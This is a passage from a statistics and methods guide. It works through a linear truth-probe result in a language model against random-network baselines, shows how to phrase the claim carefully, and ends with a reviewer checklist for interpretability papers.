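| Lead over the null mean | 9 points; 95% interval 4 to 14, from resampling whole test templates |
| Split-half agreement | Mean cosine of 0.70 between directions from halves of the training templates, over 50 splits; 0.35 in the random networks |
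| Not tested | Negated statements, other languages, other models, and whether the model uses this information |

With ten statements per template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the effective sample size is 400/2.8, or about 143. The margin of error is therefore ±5.5 percentage points, compared with ±3.3 if all 400 statements were treated as independent.

None of the 100 random networks reached 87%, so the p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. This p-value treats the 400 test statements as fixed, so the interval of 4 to 14 points is important for showing how much the lead could change with other statements.

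The random networks add little computation to the study. The researchers have to run 1,600 short sentences through each of them and fit 3,200 small probes in total.

These numbers support a claim like this:

> In one language model, a linear probe at layer 12 distinguished true from false affirmative statements with 87% accuracy (95% interval 81.5% to 92.5%; 400 statements from 40 templates). Probes on networks of the same design with random weights averaged 78%. This model's training therefore made the truth of such statements easier to decode with a linear probe.

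The new wording leaves out "detects false statements" because the test had no negated statements, and truth probes often fail on those. It gives the random networks' score next to the probe's, so readers can see that most of the probe's lead over guessing doesn't depend on training. It also uses "this model's training" instead of "layer 12" because the random networks had random embeddings too, so some of the nine points may come from the trained embeddings.

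The claim doesn't mention a "truth direction" either. The directions from two halves of the data have a cosine of 0.70, which is well above the 0.35 in random networks but still puts them about 46 degrees apart. By Lin and Liu's standard, the abstract should call the result an association. To claim that the model uses this information, the researchers would have to change the activations and measure the effect on its answers.

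### Questions for a reviewer

- What would a second team need new examples of to check the claim, and how many independent ones did the authors use?
- How did the authors choose the cases they show, and how many others did they examine?
- What does the same method score where there is nothing to find, and how many null runs is that based on?
- Did the authors repeat every choice in the null runs, including the search for the best layer, head or setting?
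- Is the number after "±" a standard deviation, a standard error or an interval, and what did the authors vary to get it?
- Would another half of the data give the same direction, circuit or list of features?
- Does the abstract mention causes, other models or other kinds of input that the authors didn't test?
- If the authors claim that the method is useful, does it beat the cheapest alternative?
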